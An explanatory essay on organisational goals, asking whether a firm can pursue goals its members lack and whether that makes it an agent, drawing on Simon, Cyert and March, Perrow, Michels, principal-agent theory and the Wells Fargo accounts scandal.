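# Whether a firm can have goals that its members lack, and whether that makes it an agent

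## What it means for a firm to have a goal

An organisational goal is an outcome that people ascribe to an organisation as a whole rather than to any one person in it, such as profit for a company or victory for an army. Scholars disagree over whether such goals exist. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March wrote that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not". In *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (2019), the economist Robert Gibbons counts this among the key ideas behind the view of the firm as a political coalition. Yet organisation theorists constantly refer to organisational goals. The sociologist Talcott Parsons, quoted in the review *Microfoundations of Organizational Goals*, defined an organisation by its orientation towards a specific goal, and Cyert and March themselves titled a chapter "Organizational goals".

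A firm is an organisation that supplies goods or services for sale. Since Ronald Coase raised the question in 1937, economists have asked why firms exist when people could trade their work piece by piece in a market. One answer, which Ouchi (1980) sets out in *Markets, bureaucracies and clans*, is that a firm can sometimes arrange the same exchanges at lower cost. This doesn't require the people in the firm to want the same thing, and Ouchi suspects that they rarely even share an understanding of what the goals are. In a typical company, the shareholders elect directors, the directors appoint and oversee the senior managers, and the managers direct the employees. Anyone in these groups whose decisions form part of the firm's conduct counts as a member.

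### Official goals, effective goals, personal goals and side effects

Official goals are the aims an organisation announces in its charter, annual report and public statements. OpenStax's textbook chapter *17.4 Goals or Outcome Statements* gives the example of a university that aims to be "the school of first choice", and says such goals are usually ambiguous because they are meant to win acceptance from the people the organisation depends on. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow's description of them as "purposely vague and general", and adds that they usually offend nobody. Because official goals rule out so little, they are weak evidence of what an organisation will do.

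In the section on goals that Perrow wrote for the encyclopedia entry *Organizations*, by Blau, Perrow and colleagues, Perrow compares a general hospital's official statements with its policies. The statements changed only gradually, while the policies changed sharply. The hospital moved from serving poor Jewish patients to serving middle-class patients, Jewish and gentile. It also put more weight on research relative to teaching and began to compete with non-Jewish hospitals, after previously avoiding such competition. Perrow calls the ends visible in the policies "operative" goals.

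An organisation's effective goal is the outcome its decisions keep tending towards as circumstances change, regardless of what is written down or what anyone in it wants. It therefore differs from what OpenStax calls operational goals, which reflect management's specific intentions. A hospital's managers may sincerely intend to reduce readmissions while the hospital's decisions keep tending towards full beds.

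Members also have personal goals, such as pay, safety, status or interesting work. These can differ from the firm's effective goal and still serve it. Kerr gives the example, which he admits is simplified, of American soldiers who want above all to get home alive. In the Second World War, soldiers went home when the war was won, so obeying orders helped them get home. In Vietnam, they went home when their tour of duty ended, whether or not the war was won, so obedience did much less for them. The soldiers had the same wish in both wars, but how useful it was to the army depended on the rule about when they could leave.

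Firms also regularly produce results that are not goals of any kind. Kerr describes an insurance company that counted returned cheques and letters of complaint to try to measure how accurately its clerks paid surgical claims. Policyholders protested when the company paid too little and mostly kept quiet when it paid too much, so new clerks soon learned to pay doubtful claims. Overpayment was steady, but it was probably a side effect. The clerks were trying to avoid complaints, so they would presumably have stopped overpaying if policyholders had started to complain about that too.

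### The test: change the circumstances

That last step, imagining a change and asking what would stay constant, is the general way to tell a goal from a side effect. William James illustrates it in *The Principles of Psychology*, in a passage reprinted in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card forever. Romeo climbs the wall that separates him from Juliet. James summarizes this as "the fixed end, the varying means". The biologist E. S. Russell listed similar marks of goal-directed activity, reproduced in The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*: action normally stops when the goal is reached, usually persists when it is not, and switches to another method when one fails.

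Philosophers have since split the idea into two conditions, plasticity and persistence, which Tugby defines in *The property of goal-directedness* (2024). A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, that would otherwise prevent the outcome. On the theory Tugby examines, a designer's intentions do not determine a system's goal. For example, a weapon can be organised so that it homes in on innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. For the same reason, a founder's intentions do not determine a firm's effective goal.

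*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns the test into a formal experiment. One of its informal examples is a firm setting a price. The price is aimed at something, because the firm would probably change it on learning that consumers had become more or less sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe only has an effect on the water, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

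Their main example is a mouse on ice, standing between two squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one with probability 0.1. The mouse moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. Choosing right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the ice gets worse and the mouse moves as it chooses only a quarter of the time, the two figures swap. A mouse that has learned about the change will then switch to choosing left, because it is still trying to end up on the right. Learning matters for firms too, since managers who have not heard of a change cannot respond to it, and their failure to respond is little evidence about the firm's goal.

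### The test on an invented firm

Alder is an imaginary maker of kitchen mixers. Its annual report includes a promise to serve its customers. Its managers and employees want good pay and a quiet life, and its shareholders want profit. Alder sells 100,000 mixers a year at a profit of £10 each, or £1,000,000. When its managers cut the price by £4, sales rise to 120,000 and profit falls to £720,000. A single price cut like this could be a mistake or an investment in future sales. The table shows what happens under four further changes, each made separately.

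| Change | If the effective goal were profit | If it were serving customers | What Alder's managers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel becomes dearer | Raise the price and sell fewer mixers | Keep the quality and charge what it costs | Hold the price and use thinner parts |
| The law forbids discounts | Keep the extra margin | Improve the mixer | Offer easy credit, including to people who will not repay |
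| Old mixers turn out to be cheap to repair | Repair them if repairs pay better than new sales | Repair them | Close the repair desk |
| The law will end all sales of mixers in a year | Stop buying sales at a loss | Warn buyers that spare parts will run out | Cut the price again |

The means differ from row to row, but the managers always take the course that sells more mixers. In the third change, they put sales ahead of customers' interests. The fourth addresses the most obvious rival explanation, that Alder is giving up profit now to earn more later, because a market about to close offers no later profit. On this evidence, Alder's effective goal is sales. Real firms may be similar. In the entry by Blau and colleagues, Perrow reports the economist William Baumol's observation that businesses often pursue higher sales even at the expense of profit, though the du Pont corporation liked to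 say that it preferred profit to higher sales.

This could come about even though nobody at Alder cares about selling mixers for its own sake. Suppose head office sets each region's budget according to last year's sales. A regional manager whose sales fall has to dismiss people and argue over what is left, so managers try to keep sales rising. The directors find the arrangement peaceful and leave it alone. The shareholders would rather have the missing £280,000, but each holds too few shares for complaining to be worthwhile. If head office tied budgets to profit instead, the pattern might disappear within a year, but that does not make sales a side effect. Tugby's definition of persistence covers disturbances within a certain range. A change in the price of steel is a disturbance that Alder has to cope with, whereas a change in the budget rule alters how Alder itself works.

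### How far the test can be trusted

The test is harder to apply outside invented cases. An organisation may fail at its goal year after year, so a count of past successes would miss the goal. Asking what the organisation would do in other circumstances helps, but Tugby shows that this raises other difficulties. A cat crouching at a mousehole would chase a mouse if one appeared, but it would also go after a bowl of cream, which it is not waiting for. And if its owner produced some salmon just as the mouse came out, the cat might lose interest in the mouse, although it had been after the mouse until then. The change meant to reveal the goal would have replaced it. A severe recession can likewise replace a firm's goal by bringing in new managers with new priorities. Adding "unless something interferes" saves the definition but makes it trivial.

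Tugby doubts that anyone will find a definition of this kind that has no counterexamples. That is tolerable for the study of firms, as long as the test is used as evidence of a goal and not as a definition. A firm's response to a single change proves little, and the useful changes are those under which two candidate goals would lead to different decisions.

Almost any goal can also be redescribed as a means to another. Perrow's example is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity that had worked only on polio and then took up various other diseases. One could say that the foundation adopted a new goal, or that its goal had always been research on disease, its own survival, or the prestige of its executives, and only the means had changed. The fact that the foundation carried on is evidence that defeating polio was not its only goal. To distinguish between the other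 possibilities, one would need to know, for instance, whether it would have dropped research if another cause had attracted more donations.

Historical cases occasionally provide the missing comparison. The leaders of the Townsend organisation, which campaigned for older Americans, accepted a change from political action to recreation when the movement was dying. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union did not return to its broader welfare work after the defeat of Prohibition, and Perrow concludes that ideological purity mattered more to it than growth or even survival. So whether an organisation aims to survive also needs to be tested, even though people often name survival as the first task of any organisation.

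### Divergence from some, most or all members

Divergence is a difference between an organisation's effective goal and its members' own goals. It comes in three grades, depending on whether the effective goal differs from the goals of some members, most members or every member.

Divergence from some members' goals is to be expected wherever people disagree. If the owner of a bakery wants profit, a baker wants shorter hours and the bakery pursues profit, the bakery's goal is simply the owner's. Divergence from most members' goals needs more explaining, because the firm's conduct consists of members' decisions, and most of the people making them would prefer a different result. Something has to get them to contribute anyway, such as wages, orders or a rule like the one about when soldiers go home. When the effective goal diverges from the goals of all members, as at Alder, the firm cannot be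 carrying out the wishes of even a powerful minority, so the explanation has to lie in how the members' decisions combine.

Which grade a case falls into depends on which members one counts and on what counts as wanting. If a company has ten thousand employees and eight directors, its goals will diverge from those of most members whenever the employees want something else, whatever the directors want. A member's own goals are the ends they pursue, as distinct from the means to those ends. Alder's regional managers want to raise sales in the sense that they try to, but the test works on people as well as on firms, and they would stop trying if their budgets stopped depending on sales. Raising sales is therefore a means for them rather than one of their own goals.

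### Two senses of "agent"

Philosophers use "agent" to mean a system that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on both. In the principal-agent relation that economists study, an agent is a person hired to act on behalf of another, the principal, as a manager acts for shareholders. "Delegate" is a clearer word for that role. A manager is an agent in both senses, and a construction company hired to build a school is a delegate whether or not companies are agents in the philosophical sense.

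Kenton and colleagues use a thinner definition, on which an agent is roughly any system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Alder meets that definition once it passes the test. The fuller definition also requires representations, and one can still doubt whose representations and goals are involved. Their thermostat example strengthens this doubt. If a heater began to cool the room, its thermostat would carry on as before, but the designers would have built it differently had they known. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent only together with the process that created it. A pricing formula at Alder is like the thermostat, and the people who rewrite the formula are like the designers. An individualist, who holds that social facts consist in or must be explained by facts about individual people, will say that these people do all the adapting.

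Whether a firm's goal differs from its members' goals is a separate question from whether the firm is an agent. Two partners who want exactly the same thing might form a firm that is an agent and shares their goal. In another case, competition might ruin every firm that fails to grow, so that the survivors tend to grow even though nobody in them wants growth and no firm represents anything. The first question is therefore whether firms really pursue goals that most or all of their members lack. The second is whether, if they do, this shows that a firm is an agent.

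## How organisation theorists explain organisational goals

Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who won the 1978 Nobel memorial prize in economics, offered an explanation of how an organisation can pursue something that its members do not personally want. In *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964), he argued that any decision has to satisfy many requirements at once, and that people's choice of which to call the goal is partly arbitrary. He added that many of these requirements come with a job and are only indirectly connected to the wishes of the person who holds it.

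### Many requirements, one of them called the goal

Simon's example is the diet problem, a standard exercise in optimisation. A planner knows the price and nutrient content of each food on a list and has to find the cheapest combination that meets certain nutritional requirements. The planner could equally well treat nutrition as the goal and cost as a constraint, although it seems natural to call low cost the goal and nutrition the constraint.

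An invented example shows why. A canteen serves only oats and beans. A portion of oats supplies 400 kilocalories and 10 grams of protein for 20p, and one of beans supplies 200 kilocalories and 20 grams for 30p. Each person needs at least 2,000 kilocalories and 80 grams of protein a day. If the canteen buys x portions of oats and y of beans per person each day, it needs 400x + 200y ≥ 2,000 and 10x + 20y ≥ 80, and it pays 20x + 30y pence. The cheapest solution is four portions of oats and two of beans, which cost £1.40.

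Now suppose the canteen has £1.40 to spend on each person, must still provide 2,000 kilocalories, and tries to provide as much protein as it can. It again buys four portions of oats and two of beans. It also buys this if it fixes the budget and the protein and tries to provide as much energy as it can. Three managers could therefore name three different goals and buy the same food.

Simon concluded that it is more accurate to call the whole set of requirements the goal than to single out any one of them. He also remarked that someone who could choose the constraints would not care who chose the quantity to maximise. In the canteen, only one menu meets all three limits, so there is nothing left to maximise.

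The label becomes less arbitrary when circumstances change. If oats rise to 25p, a canteen that minimises cost will serve the same menu and pay £1.60. A canteen that has only £1.40 will have to replace some of the beans with oats to provide enough energy, and protein will fall to about 63 grams. What the canteen gives up when prices rise shows which requirement matters most, even when a single decision doesn't. Simon's argument therefore counts only against inferring a goal from a single decision.

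### Requirements that come with a role

Simon distinguished goals, the value premises that people reason from when they decide, from motives, which are whatever causes them to adopt those premises. A canteen's buyer, for example, reasons from "at least 80 grams of protein". The buyer's motive may be a salary, and a successor with different motives would reason from the same figure. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) compares administration to play-acting, in which a good actor knows and plays the role, though roles can differ greatly in content.

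Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), uses the employment contract to explain why people apply requirements they don't care about. An employer who hires a secretary does not yet know which letters will need typing, and the secretary has no strong preference among them. It therefore suits both of them to agree on a wage now and let the employer choose the letters later. The employee accepts the employer's choices within some range, which Simon calls a zone of indifference or acceptance. Beyond that range personal motives return, and the secretary may mind very much if, for example, a letter is part of a fraud.

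A firm can pursue profit through people who never think about profit. Simon and three colleagues worked on the problem of a company with fluctuating orders, which can keep production and employment steady only by paying to hold stock. They assumed all the costs were quadratic, which made the best decision a simple linear rule. A planner who applies such a rule helps keep the company's costs low, whether or not the planner cares about them. For this reason, Simon suggested reserving "organisational goal" mainly for the requirements that define the roles at the top of the hierarchy.

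Translating a general aim into requirements for particular jobs can also change the aim. In 1934–35 Simon studied Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department ran jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the objectives, and neither appeared to be trying to expand their own agency, yet they constantly disagreed about how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. The public works administrator thought of a playground as a green oasis in a crowded city, and the recreation administrator as a place for children to play with adult help. Nobody could measure how much another dollar spent on either would further the common objective, so each administrator judged the spending by a more tangible aim. Simon calls this subgoal identification. The resulting budget need not match what either of them thought best.

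*Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* argues that Simon overstates how coherent organisations are. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Simon describes general goals that break down into intermediate ones, and members who direct their conduct towards the organisation's objectives. According to the essay, this account assumes the cooperation that a theory of organisations ought to explain, and leaves out mixed motives and conflicts of interest. The Milwaukee case supports the objection up to a point, since even two officials who agreed on the objectives could not agree on a budget. A theory that starts with roles also needs to explain who gets to define them.

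### The firm as a coalition

Richard Cyert and James March, Simon's colleagues at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, started from conflict. Augier (2009) recounts in *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School* that all three thought mainstream economics gave too little attention to the institutional and cognitive limits on decisions. Simon had already proposed that an organisation survives as long as it offers employees, investors, customers and suppliers enough to keep them contributing. Economists usually assumed that anything left over went to the owners, but Simon's theory did not predict who would get it, which leaves room for bargaining where competition is weak.

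Cyert and March describe a firm as a coalition of people with conflicting demands, whose bargaining produces the firm's objectives. Members of the coalition secure one another's cooperation through side payments, which can be money, authority, personal treatment or, very often, a commitment to some policy. Gibbons stresses that a policy commitment affects what there is to share as well as how it is shared. In Gibbons's example, the dean of a business school wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour some fields over others.

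In the same example, bargaining might produce a goal that nobody wants. Suppose the dean needs the support of three departments and promises each of them four new posts. Each department would prefer the school to grow only by its own four posts. To pay for all twelve, the dean looks for more students. When applications at home fall, the dean recruits abroad, and when the government caps student numbers, the dean starts selling short courses to executives. The school's decisions consistently tend towards growth, although no department asked for it and the dean accepts it only to stay in office. This tendency would end once the dean had paid for the twelve posts, but it could continue from one dean to the next if each has to win a majority in the same way.

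Coalitions hold together partly because their members don't try to maximise anything. Simon had proposed that people search for an option only until they find one that meets their aspiration level, the standard they regard as good enough. Simon called this satisficing. Cyert and March applied the idea to firms, which they described as having separate targets for production, stock, sales, market share and profit. They proposed that each target depends on the previous target, the firm's own results and the results of comparable firms:

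new target = a × (old target) + b × (own result) + c × (others' result), where a + b + c = 1.

For example, a firm might set its next sales target by giving a weight of 0.5 to its last target, 0.3 to its own sales and 0.2 to its rivals' sales. If it aimed to sell 100 machines and sold 90, while its rivals sold 110, its next target would be 50 + 27 + 22 = 99. A firm that repeatedly misses its target will therefore gradually become satisfied with less, unless its rivals keep doing well.

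Once a firm has met a target, it need do no more for it, so it can often meet targets that pull in different directions. When it can't, Cyert and March thought that firms generally avoid resolving the conflict. Each department deals with its own part of the problem. Managers attend to one goal at a time, for example by steadying production after complaints from the factory and then rushing orders through after complaints from customers. In good years the firm also builds up slack by giving members more than it would take to keep them, and in bad years it can cut this back before anyone leaves. Cyert and March call the result the "quasi-resolution" of conflict, because the disagreement remains.

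Later research supports the idea that goals compete for attention. *Content and process* (2023), a review of work on organisational conflict, reports Obloj and Sengul's (2020) finding that the more goals a firm pursued at once, the less likely it was to improve on a given measure. This was true of market share, costs and exports, but not of revenue and margins. The review also describes a study by Gaba and Greve (2019), which found that low profitability made airlines respond more strongly to poor safety, even though replacing aircraft models that have poor safety records is expensive and so conflicts with profit in the short term. Gaba and Greve argue that failing on both goals makes managers fear for the company's survival, since an accident could put it out of business.

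If that is right, survival passes the test for an effective goal rather well, since the airlines changed their priorities when survival seemed to require it. But this is not evidence that the airlines' goals differed from their members' goals. Managers have careers to lose if an airline collapses, and they may also want to prevent crashes because crashes kill people.

According to the coalition theory, a recession can change a firm's goal even if all the managers stay, because it may strengthen one group, such as the finance department, which then takes the firm in a new direction. Even a chief executive cannot simply choose a direction and expect the firm to follow. Gibbons quotes Cyert and March's impression that most managers spend much more time and energy managing their coalition than dealing with the outside world.

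### How effective goals drift away from official ones

A coalition's official statements may stay the same while it bargains over policy. They largely did at a general hospital studied by Charles Perrow, who inferred its "operative" goals from its policies. His paper *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961) suggests that operative goals change as power moves between groups. Every organisation has to raise capital, win acceptance, find skilled people and coordinate their work, and power tends to go to the group that handles whichever task is most critical at the time. Trustees tend to dominate a hospital while it depends on them for money and good standing in the community. Doctors take over as medical techniques become more complex, and administrators gain ground when coordination becomes the main difficulty. Each group brings its own priorities, which explains why a hospital's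 conduct can depart from its charter, but the operative goals are still largely those of the people in charge.

The German-born sociologist Robert Michels described a less obvious form of drift in goals in *Political Parties* (1911). He had belonged to the German Social Democratic Party, which was committed to democracy and to the overthrow of capitalism. To fight elections and strikes, the party needed an organisation with full-time officials. These officials acquired skills, contacts and control of the party's newspapers and funds, which made them hard for the members to replace. Their livelihoods and standing depended on the party, so they had reason to avoid anything that might lead the state to suppress it. Michels concluded that "from a means, organization becomes an end".

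Events three years later seemed to support Michels's argument. The party had long opposed militarism and called on workers to resist war. As war approached in the summer of 1914, its leaders sent two colleagues to Zurich with party funds in case the government banned the party. On 3 August its members of parliament met in private and voted by 78 to 14 to support borrowing for the war. The next day they voted for the loans as a bloc. Hugo Haase, one of the party's two chairmen, had opposed the loans in the private meeting but read out the statement supporting them.

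Michels's mechanism is only one possible explanation of the vote. Many of the deputies feared a Russian invasion or shared the patriotic mood, and might have voted the same way if the party had been in no danger. The precautions with the funds do show that the party's leaders were thinking about its survival. Even on Michels's reading, though, the party's officials wanted to preserve it. The goal of survival therefore diverged from the party's programme and from what many ordinary members wanted, but some members did hold it.

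In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the American sociologist Robert Merton described a similar change in the minds of officials. An organisation introduces rules so that its staff will act reliably. It then trains them to follow the rules strictly and rewards them for doing so, until they value compliance for its own sake and apply a rule even where it defeats its purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals. One of his examples is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian-born pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. The US Department of Labor ruled that Balchen could not have citizenship papers, because the law required five years' continuous residence and he had interrupted his by going to Antarctica. He had gone with Byrd's American expedition, on a ship under the American flag.

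Simon's secretary types letters without caring about them, whereas Merton's officials have come to care about the rules. So as displacement proceeds, an organisation may move further from its official goal while its effective goal and its members' own goals grow closer together. When a firm does something other than what it announces, its members may want exactly what it does, so the gap is not evidence that they want something else.

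### Goals that exist through shared belief

These theories explain how people come to serve organisational goals, but they do not make clear what such a goal is if only people can have goals. Some organisation theorists have recently looked for an answer in social ontology, the branch of philosophy that studies how things such as money, marriages and companies exist. A £10 note is worth £10 because people accept it and expect others to accept it. On this account, a company similarly has the goal of expanding abroad if enough of its decision-makers believe that it does, believe that their colleagues believe it too, and act accordingly. A chief executive can often create a goal by announcing it, because everyone recognises the chief executive's right to set goals.

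The account divides members into decision-makers, who can influence the goals, and role-fulfillers, who do the jobs that decision-makers have designed. Some members contribute because the goal inspires them, and others because they have accepted a duty to serve it. Role-fulfillers may contribute without knowing what the goal is. A warehouse packer can help a company drive a competitor out of business by filling boxes. In an extreme case, an owner could have a weapon built by ordering each part from a different contractor, none of whom knew what the parts were for. The account still treats the goal as shared among the decision-makers, even though the owner is the only one. Such cases are probably rare, since people with any discretion will make the wrong choices if they don't know what they are meant to achieve.

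This view fits individualism well, because the goal consists only of what people believe and do. It also explains why one person can be mistaken about an organisation's goal, and why an apparently stable organisation can change direction quickly if enough people change their minds together. If two equally powerful factions disagree about the goal, neither is simply wrong, and the organisation pursues conflicting goals.

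Suppose that the directors and managers of Alder, the imaginary mixer maker whose effective goal is sales, all mistakenly believe that it aims at profit, and believe that their colleagues think so too. If goals exist only through shared belief, Alder's goal is profit, and it is strangely bad at pursuing it. On this view, a firm cannot, by definition, have a goal that none of its decision-makers believes it has.

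Supporters of the account also argue that organisational goals are real because they help us predict what organisations and their members will do. This is a problem for the account, because the belief criterion and the prediction criterion give different answers about Alder. Its believed goal is profit, but assuming that Alder pursues profit would repeatedly give wrong predictions, while assuming that it pursues sales would give right ones. Supporters could reply that a goal also has authority over people, because a colleague can criticise a manager for neglecting the company's goal, and at Alder such criticism would appeal to profit. This is a good reason to keep the notion of a believed goal, but explaining the price cuts requires the effective goal, which is sales.

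The account still allows for a goal that no decision-maker wants, because people can believe that a company aims at something without wanting it to. Five directors might all prefer their company to stay small, while each believes that the other four are committed to expansion. They all vote for expansion, and each takes the others' votes as confirmation. Expansion is then the company's goal, even on the shared-belief account, though no director wants it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and one frank conversation could end it.

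### Whether a role's goal belongs to the person in the role

An individualist may object that none of this involves real divergence. A buyer who spends the day comparing suppliers, haggling, and trying something else when haggling fails has the goal of cutting costs in the ordinary sense. It makes no difference that the goal came with the job, since people get most of their goals from somewhere. If role goals count as members' goals, a firm that pursues low costs through its buyers shares that goal with some of its members.

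The buyer really is trying to cut costs, as the objection says, but role goals and personal goals explain different things. The role goal explains why the buyer chose one supplier over another. Personal goals explain why the buyer took the job, how hard the buyer works at it, and what would make the buyer resign. Like the pursuit of sales by Alder's regional managers, the role goal lasts only as long as the arrangement behind it. A buyer who moves to quality control may start rejecting cheap parts the next morning, and will still want a good salary and an early train home. Haase's conduct in 1914 shows the difference more starkly. An observer who knew what Haase wanted would have expected a speech against the war loans, and only his position and the party's discipline explain why he spoke for them.

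In practice, the two kinds of goal can be hard to tell apart. Simon's lecture describes a 1958 experiment in which he and Dearborn studied businessmen's responses to a case study about a company. Sales and accounting executives mostly thought the company had a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organisation. Nobody was giving them orders about the case, so their jobs had apparently shaped how they saw the world. After twenty years in purchasing, a buyer may haggle even on holiday. The role goal has then become a personal one as well, so the two diverge less than they did at the start.

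The reply shows only that a firm can pursue what its members do not personally want. An individualist can accept this, because in the ordinary case someone still pursues the goal as part of a job, and someone else wrote it into the job description. The growing business school is a harder case for the objection, because growth was in nobody's job description. The departments were trying to fill posts and the dean was trying to keep a majority, so even if role goals count as members' goals, none of them was aiming at growth for its own sake.

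## Goals changed by delegation and pay

People may not pursue the goals written into their jobs, because those who set the goals can rarely see everything they do. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, point out that a principal, such as a firm's shareholders, must give some authority to a delegate, such as its chief executive. If both look after their own interests, the delegate will sometimes make decisions the principal would not have made.

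### Hidden action, hidden information and agency costs

Hidden action means that the principal can see the outcome but not what the delegate did. When a hotel has a bad year, its owner may be unable to tell whether the manager neglected it or rain kept the guests away. Hidden information means that the delegate knows something that the principal needs to judge a decision. A manager who asks for a new kitchen may know that the old one would last another ten years. An owner who watched the manager all day would notice any neglect, but still wouldn't know whether the kitchen needed replacing.

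The obvious remedy for hidden action is to pay for results. But results depend partly on luck, and most people dislike gambling with their salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use a model that captures this trade-off. In a simple version, the hotel's takings equal the manager's effort plus luck. Effort e costs the manager ½ce² in time and fatigue, and the manager earns a salary plus a share s of the takings. The manager then chooses an effort of s/c, and the share that best balances effort against risk is

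s = 1 / (1 + rcσ²),

where r measures the manager's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the luck. If luck played no part, the best share would be 1, and the manager would work as hard as someone who owned the hotel. If rcσ² equals 1, the best share is a half, and the manager puts in half as much effort. So even the best contract leaves a gap between what the manager does and what the owner would like.

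Jensen and Meckling divide agency costs, the costs of this gap and of attempts to close it, into three parts. Principals spend money on monitoring, which includes budgets and rules as well as inspections. Delegates may spend money on bonding, which means guaranteeing that they will behave well or compensate the principal if they don't. The residual loss is the amount by which the delegate's decisions still leave the principal worse off than ideal decisions would. Suppose the hotel's owner pays an accountant £20,000 a year to check the books, the manager pays £5,000 for insurance that would compensate the owner for any theft, and the manager's choices still cost the owner £30,000. The agency costs are then £55,000. If preventing the remaining £30,000 loss would take another £40,000 of inspections, a sensible owner will accept the loss.

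Their main case is a founder who sells shares to outsiders. A sole owner who values a marble lobby at £50,000 will not pay £100,000 for it. After selling 60 per cent of the shares, the founder bears only £40,000 of the cost, and so will have the firm buy the marble. Investors who foresee this will pay less for the shares, so the founder bears the expected loss at the time of the sale. The same thing happens lower in the firm, where vice-presidents can divert some resources to their own ends because the chief executive cannot perfectly control them.

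### When managers help themselves

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith expected negligence and extravagance from company directors because they were "managers rather of other people's money than of their own". Such behaviour makes a firm's conduct diverge from what its shareholders want, but it can still serve the goal of another member. Suppose a founder spends the firm's money on a marble lobby. If the board banned spending on lobbies, the founder might order an expensive company car, and if it banned cars, a larger office. The firm's decisions would keep serving the founder's own goal of comfort. Self-dealing therefore only replaces the goal of one member or group with that of another.

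Self-dealing by many people can look more like a goal of the firm itself. If each of ten departments exaggerates its needs a little, the firm's costs may rise every year although nobody wants high costs. The rise is still probably a side effect, because if the firm cuts one department's budget, the other nine have no reason to spend more to keep total costs up. Jensen and Meckling, who deny that a firm is an individual with intentions of its own, would expect only such side effects when many people pursue their own interests. Pay can produce stronger cases of divergence, because it can make people pursue something that neither they nor their employers want for its own sake.

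### Paying for what is easy to measure

Most jobs involve several tasks, and some are much easier to measure than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding the measurable ones can draw effort away from the rest. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces but lower quality. If it checks quality carefully, its workers may instead wear out the machines.

An invented example of a bank clerk illustrates the result. The clerk is willing to work eight hours a day for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how the hours are divided between opening accounts and giving advice. Customers who receive no advice soon leave, so a day's work is worth £10 × (hours of selling) × (hours of advice) to the bank. On a fixed salary, the clerk spends four hours on each as instructed, and the day is worth £160. The bank then introduces a bonus for each account opened, because it can count accounts but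 cannot measure advice. An hour of advice is as tiring as an hour of selling but now pays less, so the clerk spends all the time selling. Even if the clerk works ten hours to earn a larger bonus, the day is worth nothing to the bank. If the clerk spends one of those ten hours giving advice out of conscience, the day is worth £90.

This is an extreme example, because the two activities compete completely for the clerk's attention and are useless without each other. In general, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for any other task that competes with it for attention. Sometimes a fixed wage is best even when some of the work can be measured well. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this helps explain why firms use bonuses less than simpler theories predict. Their example is a magazine that pays freelance writers by the word and its own reporters a fixed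 salary.

Employers can also redesign jobs. In the model, employers do better to give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the other tasks to someone else. Another method is to restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the desired ones. For instance, a bureaucrat on a fixed salary should have less freedom to deal with private business at work than a salesperson on commission, who already has a financial reason to focus on the job.

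Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss a controversy over paying teachers according to their pupils' test results. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave pupils the answers to a state test in order to earn a better performance rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model covers shifts of attention between useful tasks, but it also includes activities like this one, which improve the measure without producing what the employer wants.

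### The Wells Fargo accounts

On a much larger scale, the American bank Wells Fargo judged its branches partly by how many products they sold to each household. Its aim was eight, promoted with the slogan "Going for gr-eight". Employees had to meet sales targets and could earn bonuses for meeting them. The bank could easily count new accounts but had a much harder time telling whether customers wanted them.

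In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, published an order that included the results of Wells Fargo's own analysis. The bank's employees had opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and applied for 565,443 credit cards that customers might not have authorised. Some had moved money from customers' existing accounts into new ones to make these appear to be in use. Others had invented email addresses or ordered debit cards without telling the customer. The bank, which had by then dismissed about 5,300 people, agreed to pay $185 million to the bureau, another federal regulator, and the city and county of Los Angeles. In August 2017, after examining a longer period, it raised its estimate to about 3.5 million potentially unauthorised accounts, and in 2020 it paid $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations.

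The accounts directly brought in only about $2.4 million in fees, or little more than a dollar each, according to the bureau's order. There is also no reason to think the employees cared how many accounts the bank had. They wanted to keep their jobs and earn their bonuses. In an April 2017 report, the bank's independent directors blamed the combination of sales goals and aggressive management. They found that senior managers had set targets while expecting only about half of the regions to meet them.

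The branches' conduct passes the test for an effective goal fairly well. When too few customers were willing, employees found other ways to add to the count. The bank abolished product sales goals in October 2016, and by its own figures customers opened 44 per cent fewer current accounts that month than a year earlier. The scandal must have caused some of this fall, since it gave people a good reason to avoid the bank.

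It is less clear that no member shared the goal. Senior executives did want a high number of products per household, and reported the figure to investors as evidence of success. They valued it mainly as a sign that customers were bringing more of their business to the bank, which accounts opened without customers' knowledge did not show. But a high figure also helped the executives' own standing, even when it was false. The case is therefore strong evidence that a pay system can lead thousands of people to pursue a number that few of them care about, but weaker evidence that nobody at the top wanted the number to rise.

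### Giving a manager a different goal on purpose

Wells Fargo's leaders presumably chose their measure because they thought it would serve the bank. Owners can also deliberately give a manager a goal they do not hold themselves. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a rational person may gain by choosing an irrational delegate. For example, a seller who sends a stubborn negotiator may get a better price because the buyer knows haggling is pointless.

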